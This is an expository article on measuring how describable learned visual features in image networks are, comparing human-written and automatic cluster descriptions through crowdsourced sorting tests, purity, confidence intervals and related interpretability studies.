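# Measuring How Describable Learned Visual Features Are with Human and Automatic Captions

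## What a visual feature is and how it gets a verbal label

Describability measures how well a short text conveys what some part of a vision network responds to. People read the text without seeing any example images, then try to pick out the pictures that part responds to. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) introduced the measure in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*. Earlier studies had mostly asked people whether a group of images seemed to share a concept, and to name it if so, without testing the name.

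Labels matter because people act on them, and a wrong label can lead them to change the wrong part of a network. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced the labelling system MILAN in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on pictures, half of which had the correct class name printed in a corner, and the network came to rely on the printed words. They then searched MILAN's labels for "text", "word" and "letter", which matched 300 of the 1,024 units they examined. Switching off 13 of those units raised accuracy on pictures with misleading words by 4.9 percentage points.

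### Neurons, directions, clusters and latents

A feature is anything inside a vision network that responds to some images and not to others. The most familiar kind is the neuron, a unit in one layer whose value, called its activation, changes with the input. In convolutional networks, researchers usually use "neuron" to mean a channel, which is one small filter that the network applies at every position in the image. The output is a grid of activations, high where the filter's pattern occurs and low elsewhere.

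Ranking whole images requires one number per image, so the grid has to be pooled. *LINE* (2026), a method for labelling vision neurons, pools over all positions, and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) takes the average. The choice of pooling affects which images represent the channel, because averaging favours images in which the pattern fills the frame, while taking the maximum would favour images with one strong patch.

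A feature can also be a direction, meaning a weighted sum of the neurons in a layer. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) treat directions as the basic units of a network. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Some directions match human concepts better than others. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) randomly rotated the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, into 256 new directions. The rotation loses no information, so a network could classify scenes just as well from the rotated version, but the number of distinct human concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%.

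Laina and colleagues studied image clusters from self-supervised networks, which learn without human labels. One network, SeLa, sorts its training images into 3,000 clusters as it learns. Another, MoCo, only gives each image a position in a continuous space, so the researchers ran a standard clustering algorithm on those positions to get 3,000 clusters as well. An image is either in a cluster or not, so nobody has to choose a cut-off for membership.

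Many neurons can't be described by a single label. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they generated artificial images to excite it, the images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car bonnets, with no subtle quality common to all of them. Such a neuron is called polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network has more things to represent than it has neurons and therefore spreads each thing over several neurons, so each neuron helps represent several things.

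In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the people behind that account, argued against it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, blaming InceptionV1's architecture and the weak tools of the time instead. The essay presents this explanation as a working hypothesis. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. For language models, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their result concerns a neuron's effect on the rest of the network. A label written from images describes only what makes the neuron fire, and unrelated things can make the same neuron fire, whatever the cause. Hernandez and colleagues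 show a neuron that fires on dog faces and cupcakes, which look alike in photographs but have little else in common, and MILAN's label for it left out the cupcakes.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get around polysemantic neurons. An SAE is a second, small network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder takes a layer's activation vector and converts it into a new list of numbers, the latents, usually a much longer list. Its decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from them. Training minimises

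loss = reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty,

where λ sets how strongly the penalty pushes latents towards zero. Some versions drop the penalty and simply cap how many latents may be active; Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, set the cap at 20 and tried latent lists up to 64 times as long as the original vector. With so few latents active at a time, the hope is that each will stand for one thing. In their illustration, an original neuron fires on objects from cellphones to rulers, and an SAE latent from the same layer fires on parrots.

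However, that loss doesn't measure human understanding. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) argue that a long list of latents, sparse activity and nearly independent directions may all be necessary for interpretable latents but don't guarantee them. They also call the existing results on the interpretability of SAE features inconclusive. An SAE latent therefore needs a label, and that label needs to be checked, just as with a neuron.

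### From activations to a set of images

To put any of these features into words, somebody first has to turn it into a set of images. Laina and colleagues write the set as

$$\mathcal{X}_c = \{x : \phi_c(x) = 1\},$$

where $\phi_c$ gives 1 for images that belong to feature $c$ and 0 for the rest. For a cluster, $\phi_c(x)$ is 1 when image $x$ sits in the cluster. For a neuron, a direction or an SAE latent it is 1 when the activation exceeds a threshold.

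Hernandez and colleagues found a neuron in a convolutional network for classifying scenes. It fires on patches of grass near animals but not on other grass. To find such patterns, researchers first run the network on a large set of images, called a probing dataset, and record the neuron's activation at every position in each image. Bau and colleagues built one such dataset, Broden, in which most images have pixel-level labels for objects, parts and materials.

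Hernandez and colleagues then set a threshold at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations and keep the 15 images with the strongest response. Bau and colleagues set theirs so that activations exceed it at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. Since the activation grid is much coarser than the image, they stretch it to full size by interpolation and keep the area above the threshold as a mask. For the grass neuron, this gives 15 photographs, each with a patch of grass highlighted.

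These 15 masked photographs are the exemplar set. They represent the feature from then on, and whoever writes the label usually sees nothing else. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the visible regions don't fully characterise what a neuron does in the network, but use them because earlier work had obtained useful information from such regions alone. There is also nothing special about the number 15. To score how narrowly a neuron is focused, Pach and colleagues weight every image by its activation rather than use a fixed number of top images, because neurons differ so much in how specialised they are.

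### What a label predicts

A person looking at the 15 highlighted patches could reasonably write "grass". Both "grass" and "grass near animals" are true of every patch, and the exemplar set gives no reason to prefer one to the other, except that an attentive writer may notice the animals just outside the highlighted areas.

The two labels give different predictions only for images of grass without animals. For a photograph of an empty football pitch, "grass" predicts a strong activation, while "grass near animals" correctly predicts none. Both labels predict activation for a sheep in a meadow and no activation for a kitchen. By construction, the exemplar set contains no images of grass without animals, so it can't be used to show that "grass" is the worse label.

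The result of any test of the label also depends on which images are compared. Suppose someone reads a label and has to say which of two images belongs to the feature, the sheep in the meadow or the kitchen. They will choose correctly whether the label is "grass" or "grass near animals". If the empty pitch replaces the kitchen, someone who reads "grass" can only guess, because both images show grass.

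A label can also fit the top images but name the wrong thing. Bouanani and colleagues describe a neuron that fires on cartons. Because cats like to sit in cartons, many of its top images contain cats, and a system that sees only those images may label the neuron "cat". A neuron for spiderwebs gets the label "spider" for the same reason. To prevent this, they pair each top image with the most similar image in the probing dataset on which the neuron's activation is below its own average. For the carton neuron, this could be a cat without a carton. The labeler then has to name what the top images have and the paired images lack.

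A label's wording can also be ambiguous. On the MILAN project page, Hernandez and colleagues describe a unit that responds most strongly to "birds and poles". This could mean that the unit detects birds sitting on poles, or that it is polysemantic and responds to either birds or poles. Only under the second reading should the unit respond strongly to a photograph of a lamp post with no bird on it.

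### Describing a group instead of a picture

Image captioning was an established field before anyone used it to label features, but its systems don't transfer directly, because a caption describes one picture and a label has to describe what a set of images has in common. "A brown cow beside a wooden fence" may be an excellent caption for one of the grass neuron's photographs and false of the other 14. Often the label has to describe only what the highlighted regions share, which can be something no ordinary caption would mention. One MILAN example is a unit in an early layer of AlexNet that responds to horizontal lines along the lower edge of objects. Hernandez and colleagues judged the existing caption collections unsuitable because these record scene-level details of single images, so they paid people to describe sets of regions instead.

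A good label fits most members of its own group and excludes members of other groups. Laina and colleagues, who call this kind of labeling class-level captioning, give the example of "organism". The description may be accurate for every image in a cluster, but it would be equally accurate for many other clusters, so a reader learns almost nothing about which images belong to this one.

How specific a label must be depends on what the other groups are. ImageNet, the photo collection that Laina and colleagues used, has 1,000 categories, one of which is volleyball. SeLa divides the same photographs into 3,000 clusters and separates beach volleyball from indoor volleyball. "Volleyball" is a good label for the ImageNet category, but it describes both SeLa clusters, so it is too broad for either one, though less so than "organism".

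Adding detail to a label helps exclude other groups, but each detail may be wrong for some members of the group being described. No choice of words fully removes this tension. The problem is worse for a polysemantic feature, because its label must either become a list or leave out part of the feature.

### Who writes and who judges

Writing the label and judging whether images fit it are separate tasks, and a person or a machine can do either one.

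The machine is often a vision-language model, a model that relates images to text. Some of these models generate text from pictures. Others, such as CLIP and SigLIP, turn images and text into vectors in one shared space, where a picture and a fitting description lie close together. A program that writes labels can use this closeness to search thousands of candidate phrases for the one nearest to the exemplar images, and a program that judges labels can use it to measure how well any new image fits a given phrase. Bouanani and colleagues use a text-generating model to propose candidate labels, a CLIP model to pick among them, and SigLIP to supply one of the scores for the result.

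Laina and colleagues had people test both hand-written and automatic descriptions. As an automated check, they also typed a description into an image search engine and looked at whether the network put the retrieved pictures into the right cluster. Together, these tests fill every cell of the table below.

| | A person judges | A machine judges |
|---|---|---|
| **A person writes** | Laina and colleagues: people sort images using a hand-written description | Laina and colleagues: the network sorts pictures that an image search returns for the hand-written description |
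| **A machine writes** | Laina and colleagues: people sort images using an automatic description. Bau and colleagues: raters answer yes or no to whether an automatic label describes most of 15 image patches | Laina and colleagues: the same image-search check on automatic descriptions. Chiaburu and colleagues: a language model writes the label, and the same or another one predicts activations from it |

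Finding out whether people or machines write better labels requires comparing cells in the same column, where the judge stays the same. Comparing cells in the same row shows whether two kinds of judge agree about one kind of label. If a study compares human labels scored by human judges with automatic labels scored by a machine judge, a difference in scores could come from the labels or the judges.

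Researchers often score an automatic label by how closely its wording resembles a label that a person wrote for the same feature. This procedure does not fit in the table. No one looks at an image during this scoring, so if the person wrote "grass", a system that also writes "grass" gets the full score, and one that writes "grass near animals" gets a lower score.

The machine column also needs care, because the same few models can fill several roles. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes CLIP as arguably the default vision component of multimodal language models, which makes it a natural model to study, and Pach and colleagues trained their SAEs on it. A CLIP-type model can therefore be the network being studied, generate the labels and score them. If it tends to confuse cartons with the cats inside them, it may make the same error in all three roles, and the score will then not reveal it.

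## Describability as a test of sorting images from a description

Describability replaced an older practice of asking people to name what a feature's top images had in common. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) showed crowd workers the 60 image regions that activated a unit most strongly. The workers typed a theme, such as "car" or "vertical lines", then marked the regions that didn't fit it. A unit's precision was the share of regions that fit, and around 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%.

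Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, used two expert annotators instead. For each filter and object category, an expert looked at the ten strongest responses and named a concept if the highlighted areas covered the same one in at least seven of them. On questions both experts answered, they agreed 79% of the time on the type of answer (object part, background, something else, no concept, or not sure).

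Neither procedure tests the name given to a feature. Zhou and colleagues' workers judged the images against a theme they had made up themselves, so a vaguer theme could only raise a unit's precision. The two experts could agree that a filter responds to an object part and still name different parts. Laina and colleagues considered such answers subjective even after averaging over several annotators. They instead measured accuracy, reasoning that if a group of images makes sense to someone, that person should be able to recognise another member of it.

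### Coherence: learning a group from examples

Each task starts with ten random images from a cluster, which serve as the reference set. The researchers then draw one more image from the cluster, $x_0$, and one image from outside it, $x_1$. A coin flip, $z$, decides which of the two comes first on the screen. The participant sees the ten reference images and the two query images, and picks the query image that fits the reference set better. Coherence is the share of correct picks:

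$$C(\mathcal{X}_c) = \mathbb{E}_T\left[z = h(\hat{\mathcal{X}}_c, x_z, x_{1-z})\right]$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal{X}}_c$ is the reference set and $h$ is the participant's answer. The bracket is 1 if the answer matches the coin flip and 0 otherwise, and the average is over tasks and participants. Participants don't have to describe the images, so a cluster can score 100% even if no one can say what its images have in common.

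A participant who has learned nothing will be right half the time, whether they guess or always pick the first image, because the coin flip makes the right image equally likely to be in either position. The useful part of the scale therefore runs from 50% to 100%. If people either recognise the right image or guess, a score of 75% means they recognised it in half of the tasks.

### Describability: replacing the examples with text

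The describability test uses the same pairs of query images, but a short description $D_c$ takes the place of the reference set:

$$C(\mathcal{X}_c, D_c) = \mathbb{E}\left[z = h(D_c, x_z, x_{1-z})\right]$$

Because both scores use the same pairs, a difference between a cluster's two scores mostly reflects the switch from pictures to words. Either score can be higher. Laina and colleagues found that people sorted some clusters better from a description, such as "low quality photo", than from ten examples. A viewer shown ten blurry photographs of unrelated things looks for a common subject, and the description makes clear that there isn't one.

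### Clusters, tasks and participants

To choose which of the 3,000 SeLa and 3,000 MoCo clusters to test, Laina and colleagues calculated how closely each cluster matched a single ImageNet category. They call this purity:

$$\Pi(\mathcal{X}_c) = 1 - \frac{H(l(\mathcal{X}_c))}{\log K}$$

The function $l$ maps each image to its ImageNet label, $H$ is the entropy of the labels within the cluster, and $K$ is the number of ImageNet categories, 1,000. Entropy is zero when every image has the same label, which gives a purity of 1. An even split between two labels gives 0.90, and an even split among ten gives 0.67. The least pure clusters in the study had purities between 0.3 and 0.4, equivalent to an even split among about 60 to 125 labels.

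The researchers divided the scale from 0.3 to 1 into seven ranges and sampled ten clusters per range from each network, for a total of 140 clusters. Each cluster got 20 tasks for each combination of the two versions of the coherence test and the two sources of descriptions, which made 11,200 tasks. Three people on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk answered each task. Another 800 tasks used 20 ordinary ImageNet categories as a check on the method. A total of 25,829 participants answered the 12,000 tasks.

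In the describability tasks, each person could complete only one task per cluster per day. Without this limit, someone who saw the same description with many pairs of images might have learned from the images what the cluster contained. Their later answers would have reflected that knowledge as well as the description.

The SeLa clusters in the lowest purity range show how raw answers become a score. Ten clusters, 20 tasks and three people make 600 answers. The reported coherence of 71.8% corresponds to 431 correct ones. For the confidence interval, the researchers used the Clopper–Pearson method, which works directly from the binomial distribution. Its lower limit is the true accuracy at which 431 or more correct answers would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the accuracy at which 431 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The result is 68.0% to 75.4%. The usual approximation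 comes very close:

$$0.718 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.718 \times 0.282}{600}} \approx 0.682 \text{ to } 0.754$$

Both calculations treat the 600 answers as independent, which isn't quite true because three people judged each pair and all the pairs came from only ten clusters. The interval is therefore probably too narrow as an estimate for all SeLa clusters of similar purity.

### Coherence with easy and hard wrong answers

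In the first version of the coherence test, $x_1$ was a random image from anywhere outside the cluster. In the second it was a hard negative, an image from the most similar other cluster. To find that cluster, Laina and colleagues averaged the feature vectors of each cluster's images and chose the nearest average:

$$c^* = \arg\min_{c' \neq c} \left|\alpha(\mathcal{X}_c) - \alpha(\mathcal{X}_{c'})\right|$$

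where $\alpha$ is the average feature vector. The table gives coherence in per cent for both versions.

| Purity | SeLa, random | MoCo, random | SeLa, hard | MoCo, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 89.8 | 55.3 | 56.8 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 60.0 | 63.2 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 96.5 | 71.8 | 62.5 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 63.2 | 64.7 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 65.3 | 63.5 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 63.8 | 64.3 |
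| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 72.2 | 74.8 |

With random negatives, the ImageNet categories scored 99.0%, and most clusters came close. The main exception is the SeLa clusters in the lowest purity range, many of which consist of blurry or grainy pictures. Above that range, purity makes little difference. People almost always recognise the members of a cluster with a purity of 0.6, even though it mixes many ImageNet labels.

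Low purity doesn't have to mean a cluster is hard to understand. One SeLa cluster shows babies, and people find it easy to recognise, but its purity is only intermediate. ImageNet has no label for babies, so the cluster's most common label is "bassinet". The two networks' clusterings also resemble each other more than either resembles ImageNet. On a measure of overlap that corrects for chance, they score 44.0 against each other, while SeLa scores 40.7 against ImageNet and MoCo 37.3. Many of these groupings seem to be real visual regularities that ImageNet's categories leave out.

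With hard negatives, however, no range reaches 75%, and the least pure clusters are barely above chance. The three people who judged the same pair also didn't agree much. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, was 0.07 for the least pure SeLa clusters and no higher than 0.52 anywhere. This suggests that people were guessing rather than sharing a misunderstanding.

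A coherent cluster can still get a low score with hard negatives. Each network has three times as many clusters as ImageNet has categories, so a cluster's nearest neighbour often shows the same thing. Some neighbours differ visibly, such as SeLa's separate clusters of snow leopard portraits and snow leopards shown full-length. But when two clusters look the same, even one that anyone would understand gets a low score. Laina and colleagues say that the hard-negative score alone is a poor guide to a cluster's overall coherence. Random negatives test whether people grasp the general idea of a cluster, while hard negatives test whether they can also tell it apart from similar clusters.

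### What a describability score mixes together

As with "grass" and "grass near animals", a description's score depends on the wrong answers, and a little algebra shows by how much. Suppose a description is true of a share $r$ of the cluster's images and of a share $q$ of the images used as wrong answers. Suppose also that readers pick the image that fits, and guess when both fit or neither does. The expected score is then

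$$\frac{1 + r - q}{2}.$$

The description "dog" is true of every image in a cluster of sleeping dogs, so $r = 1$. If one in ten of the images outside the cluster shows a dog, random negatives give $q = 0.1$ and an expected score of 95%. The much more specific "sleeping dog" can add at most five points, and a single cluster has only 60 answers per test, too few to tell 95% from 100% reliably. If the negatives are all awake dogs, the expected score for "dog" drops to 50%, while "sleeping dog" stays near 100%.

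With random negatives, then, the score mostly measures how much of the cluster a description covers, and barely measures how well it excludes similar images. Human readers make this worse because they can choose correctly even when the description is false. A NeurIPS reviewer of Laina and colleagues' paper imagined a caption that names the wrong food. A reader would still choose correctly if one query image showed food and the other showed a car. Another reviewer objected that random negatives probably made the task too easy, and the researchers added results with hard negatives in reply. They ran that version only with reference images, so all of their describability scores come from random negatives.

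The score also depends on the quality of the cluster. When a cluster has no common theme, no description can be true of most of its members, so $r$ stays low whoever writes the text. A describability of 65% could mean a careless description of a clear cluster or the best possible description of a muddled one. Comparing the score with the cluster's coherence helps to separate the two, but imperfectly, because a description can outperform examples. It is safer to compare two descriptions of the same cluster on the same pairs of images, since the cluster can't explain the difference.

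A correct description can also fail if readers don't know what it means. For the 20 ImageNet categories, the description was the category name, and people sorted the images with 95.6% accuracy, a few points lower than with example images. One of the names was "admiral", which refers to a butterfly in ImageNet, but a reader could easily have looked for a naval officer. It isn't clear how much of the gap comes from such cases.

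### Later tests without words

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran a test much like coherence on 767 units from nine networks. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. They were right about 80% of the time for every network, and newer networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, a design from almost a decade earlier.

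Those query images came from the extremes of each unit's range. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme images, starting with ones around the 99th percentile of activation, and accuracy fell sharply. Units that were easy in the first version were not reliably easy in the harder versions. The choice of image for the right answer can therefore affect a score as much as the choice of image for the wrong one. Clusters avoid part of this problem because every member counts equally and any of them can be the right answer.

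A control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) then cast doubt on the 50% baseline. It kept the weakly activating images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have had to guess, but they still got 60.0% right for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently by ruling out the query image that resembled the weakly activating set. ResNet-50 scored higher in the original study, 83% to 80%, but it is 23 points above its new baseline while ViT-B/32 is more than 26 points above its own, so the order reverses. The 2020 coherence test is less exposed to this shortcut because its participants saw members of the cluster but no counterexamples.

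To remove the shortcut altogether, the same group dropped the second image and had people predict where in a picture a feature would fire. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) reports the results for SAE latents from six vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. Participants saw a synthetic image that excites the latent, nine of the images that activate it most strongly, and heatmaps of where it fires in each. They then clicked where they expected it to fire in a new image.

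The score compares the click with a heatmap of the new image. Let $p$ be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than the value at the click, and $p_\mu$ the same share for the heatmap's mean value. Then

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the mean lies at the 70th percentile and the click at the 91st, the score is 0.85. The researchers call 0.5 chance level, but it is actually the score for clicking on a spot of average activation. Random clicks would average 0.40 in this example, because most of the image lies below the mean.

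Colin and colleagues used clicks from 228 participants to calculate a median score of 86% for ViT-B, a network that learned from human category labels. The two self-supervised networks of the same size scored lower, DINOv2 at 71% and DINOv3 at about 80%. CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from pairs of images and text, scored 79.7% and 71.4%. Self-supervised clusters had scored nearly the same as ImageNet categories on random-negative coherence. The two results don't contradict each other, because one is for clusters and the other for SAE latents, but the location test leaves much more room for differences to appear.

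The size of the differences depends on the heatmaps, which are themselves estimates. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a second method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, while its lead over DINOv2 stayed at about nine points. The evidence that self-supervised features are harder to understand is therefore solid for DINOv2 but weak for DINOv3. The researchers also chose latents by their importance for classifying ImageNet pictures, which may favour networks that learned from category labels.

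Further training can also change a self-supervised model's score. In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (2026), Colin, Oliver and Serre compared DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had trained further on human judgements of which images look alike. The median score rose from 71.2% to 86.8%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 84% to 77%. The further-trained version's features covered smaller, more sharply confined areas.

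This clicking test suits features confined to one part of an image, because people have a definite place to click. A feature that responds to blur or poor image quality has no particular location, so people could understand it perfectly and still score badly. The describability test avoids this problem because people can sort whole images by a description such as "low quality photo".

Colin and colleagues also had participants describe features in their own words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Of the six networks, DINOv2's features received the highest average confidence, 3.68, although people were worst at locating them. Independent descriptions of the same feature also agreed less for DINOv2 than for any other network. The older naming studies relied on an annotator's feeling that a group of images makes sense, but that feeling can evidently be strongest when the annotator understands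 the feature poorly.

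## Human and automatic descriptions compared on the same image clusters

Laina and colleagues also used the describability test to see whether software can describe clusters as well as people can. Each of their 140 clusters had one description written by a person and one chosen by a program, and participants sorted the same pairs of images using one description or the other. Because the clusters, images and kind of participant stayed the same, any difference in score must come from the wording or from chance.

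### Picking one caption to stand for a cluster

In 2020 there was no dataset of captions for whole clusters on which to train a network, so Laina and colleagues borrowed an idea from text summarisation, where a program can summarise a document by picking its most representative sentence. Their program captions each image separately, then picks the caption that best represents the cluster.

The captions came from Att2in, a captioning network whose design dates from 2017 and which had learned from web pictures and their accompanying text. A second network, Sentence-BERT, converted each caption into a vector $\psi(s)$ of 1,024 numbers, such that captions with similar meanings get similar vectors. The distance between two captions is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

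$$d(s,s') = 1 - \frac{\psi(s)^T\psi(s')}{\|\psi(s)\|\,\|\psi(s')\|}$$

Two captions whose vectors point the same way have a distance of 0, and two whose vectors are at right angles have a distance of 1. The program then picks

$$D_c = \arg\min_{s}\,\bigl[A(s) - B(s)\bigr], \qquad A(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t \neq s} d(s,t), \qquad B(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{u} d(s,u)$$

where $s$ and $t$ are any of the $n$ captions from cluster $c$, and $u$ is any of the $m$ captions from outside it. The first term, $A(s)$, is the average distance to the cluster's own captions, and the second, $B(s)$, is the average distance to everyone else's. A good candidate has a small first term and a large second one.

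Suppose a cluster of sleeping dogs has only three images, and the rest of the dataset consists of two images with the captions "a dog in a field" and "dogs playing in the grass". With invented but plausible distances, the calculation looks like this:

| Candidate | Distances inside the cluster | Distances outside | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog" | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60/3 − 0.50/2 = −0.05 |
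| "a dog sleeping on a sofa" | 0.30, 0.36 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.66/3 − 1.20/2 = −0.38 |
| "a puppy asleep on a bed" | 0.30, 0.36 | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.66/3 − 1.10/2 = −0.33 |

The first sum has two distances but is divided by three because the formula also counts the candidate itself. "A dog" is closest to the cluster's other captions, so the first term alone would select it. But it is also close to captions outside the cluster, so with the second term included, the formula selects "a dog sleeping on a sofa" instead.

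The winning caption is still wrong about the puppy on the bed. "A sleeping dog" would fit all three images, but the program can't choose it because no single image has that caption. A NeurIPS reviewer of Laina and colleagues' paper made this objection, pointing out that describing a group often requires a more abstract description.

The second term is also weaker than the toy case suggests. In the real data, it averages over the captions of 2,999 other clusters, so the most similar cluster carries only about 1/3,000 of the weight. The formula therefore discourages captions that suit images in general but does little to prevent a caption that suits the most similar cluster equally well, and many clusters did end up sharing a caption.

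### Scores by purity

The table gives the percentage of correct choices with its 95% confidence interval. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the three people who judged each pair.

| Network, purity | Human description | Agreement | Automatic description | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa, 0.3–0.4 | 84.2 (81.0–87.0) | 0.637 | 78.7 (75.2–81.9) | 0.445 |
| SeLa, 0.4–0.5 | 95.3 (93.3–96.9) | 0.901 | 93.3 (91.0–95.2) | 0.845 |
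| SeLa, 0.5–0.6 | 94.3 (92.2–96.0) | 0.872 | 94.5 (92.4–96.2) | 0.880 |
| SeLa, 0.6–0.7 | 97.0 (95.3–98.2) | 0.960 | 96.0 (94.1–97.4) | 0.909 |
| SeLa, 0.7–0.8 | 95.8 (93.9–97.3) | 0.918 | 94.8 (92.7–96.5) | 0.887 |
| SeLa, 0.8–0.9 | 99.0 (97.8–99.6) | 0.982 | 98.2 (96.7–99.1) | 0.971 |
| SeLa, 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 (97.6–99.5) | 0.984 | 97.3 (95.7–98.5) | 0.946 |
| MoCo, 0.3–0.4 | 78.3 (74.8–81.6) | 0.559 | 83.7 (80.5–86.5) | 0.604 |
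| MoCo, 0.4–0.5 | 95.0 (92.9–96.6) | 0.879 | 90.7 (88.1–92.9) | 0.764 |
| MoCo, 0.5–0.6 | 96.5 (94.7–97.8) | 0.912 | 92.7 (90.3–94.6) | 0.847 |
| MoCo, 0.6–0.7 | 96.3 (94.5–97.7) | 0.919 | 96.8 (95.1–98.1) | 0.948 |
| MoCo, 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 (96.5–99.0) | 0.973 | 97.3 (95.7–98.5) | 0.950 |
| MoCo, 0.8–0.9 | 97.8 (96.3–98.8) | 0.966 | 98.7 (97.4–99.4) | 0.982 |
| MoCo, 0.9–1.0 | 98.5 (97.2–99.3) | 0.970 | 97.3 (95.7–98.5) | 0.959 |

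Averaged over the seven ranges, human descriptions score 94.9% and automatic ones 93.3% for SeLa. For MoCo, the averages are 94.3% and 93.9%. Human descriptions score higher in ten of the 14 rows, and by an average of 1.1 points over both networks. People chose the wrong image 5.4% of the time with a human description and 6.4% with an automatic one, about a fifth more often.

These averages weight every purity range equally, regardless of how many of a network's 3,000 clusters fall into it, so they don't estimate the score for the whole network.

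The agreement figures help explain people's wrong choices. If the three people judging each pair had either all recognised the right image or all guessed, alpha would be about twice the score minus one. For automatic descriptions of the least pure SeLa clusters, that would be 0.57, but the actual alpha is 0.445, so evidently some descriptions helped some people recognise the right image while others had to guess.

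A misleading description would have the opposite effect, because people would agree on the wrong image. There are signs of this even among the human descriptions. In SeLa's 0.6–0.7 range, 18 of 600 answers were wrong. An alpha of 0.96 implies at most about six split votes, which can account for at most 12 of those errors. The other six errors mean that in at least two tasks, all three readers must have picked the wrong image.

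### The least pure clusters

Most of the variation is in the lowest purity range, where the two networks give opposite results. Human descriptions lead by 5.5 points for SeLa, and automatic ones lead by 5.4 points for MoCo. Each gap would be statistically significant if every answer were independent. Pooling the two networks leaves almost no gap, with 81.3% for human descriptions and 81.2% for automatic ones.

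Each row has only ten clusters, so if one description leaves readers guessing and its cluster scores 50% instead of 95%, the row's average falls by 4.5 points. One or two such failures among the human descriptions for MoCo and the automatic descriptions for SeLa would be enough to produce both results. There may also be a systematic reason. A person describing a muddled cluster may name a specific theme that fits only some of the images, while a vague caption fits more of them, which helps when the wrong answers are random.

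MoCo's small average gap comes mostly from this one reversal. Without the lowest range, human descriptions score 1.4 points higher than automatic ones for MoCo and 1.0 points higher for SeLa.

Describability can exceed coherence. For SeLa's least pure clusters, people scored an average of 71.8% with ten examples, 84.2% with the human description and 78.7% with the automatic one. For MoCo's least pure clusters, people scored 89.8% with examples, well above their score with either description, so images within those clusters had something in common that people could see but neither description conveyed.

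The 20 ImageNet categories, which are perfectly clean groups with official names, scored 99.0% with examples and 95.6% (94.3–96.7) with their names, a difference of about 41 wrong answers out of 1,200. Misread names could explain the whole difference, since "monarch" and "admiral" are both butterflies in ImageNet, and readers would have given about 60 wrong answers if they had guessed on those two names. Automatic descriptions scored above 95.6% in seven of the 14 rows, so a plain caption for a slightly mixed cluster can be more useful to a reader than the correct name for a pure one.

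### Image search and direct ratings

Laina and colleagues also checked the descriptions without human judges, using Google image search to find ten pictures for each description and having the SeLa network sort them into clusters. Random guessing among the 3,000 clusters would be correct about 0.03% of the time.

For comparison, they also searched with an image from the cluster instead of text, and with captions chosen by simpler versions of their formula. The "two-way" column shows how often the network rated a retrieved picture as more likely to belong to the cluster than a picture retrieved for some other cluster. All figures are percentages.

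| Search query | All clusters, first choice | All clusters, top five | All clusters, two-way | 70 tested clusters, first choice | 70 tested clusters, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random image from the cluster | 4.83 | 12.83 | 82.50 | 7.16 | 17.62 |
| Most representative image | 4.05 | 17.41 | 86.00 | 12.48 | 27.74 |
| Caption picked by word overlap (ROUGE) | 6.12 | 16.06 | 87.77 | 12.18 | 28.18 |
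| Caption picked without the outside term | 7.64 | 19.10 | 89.48 | 11.71 | 27.14 |
| Caption picked with the full formula | 7.88 | 20.29 | 91.18 | 12.57 | 30.21 |
| Human description | – | – | – | 18.35 | 34.30 |

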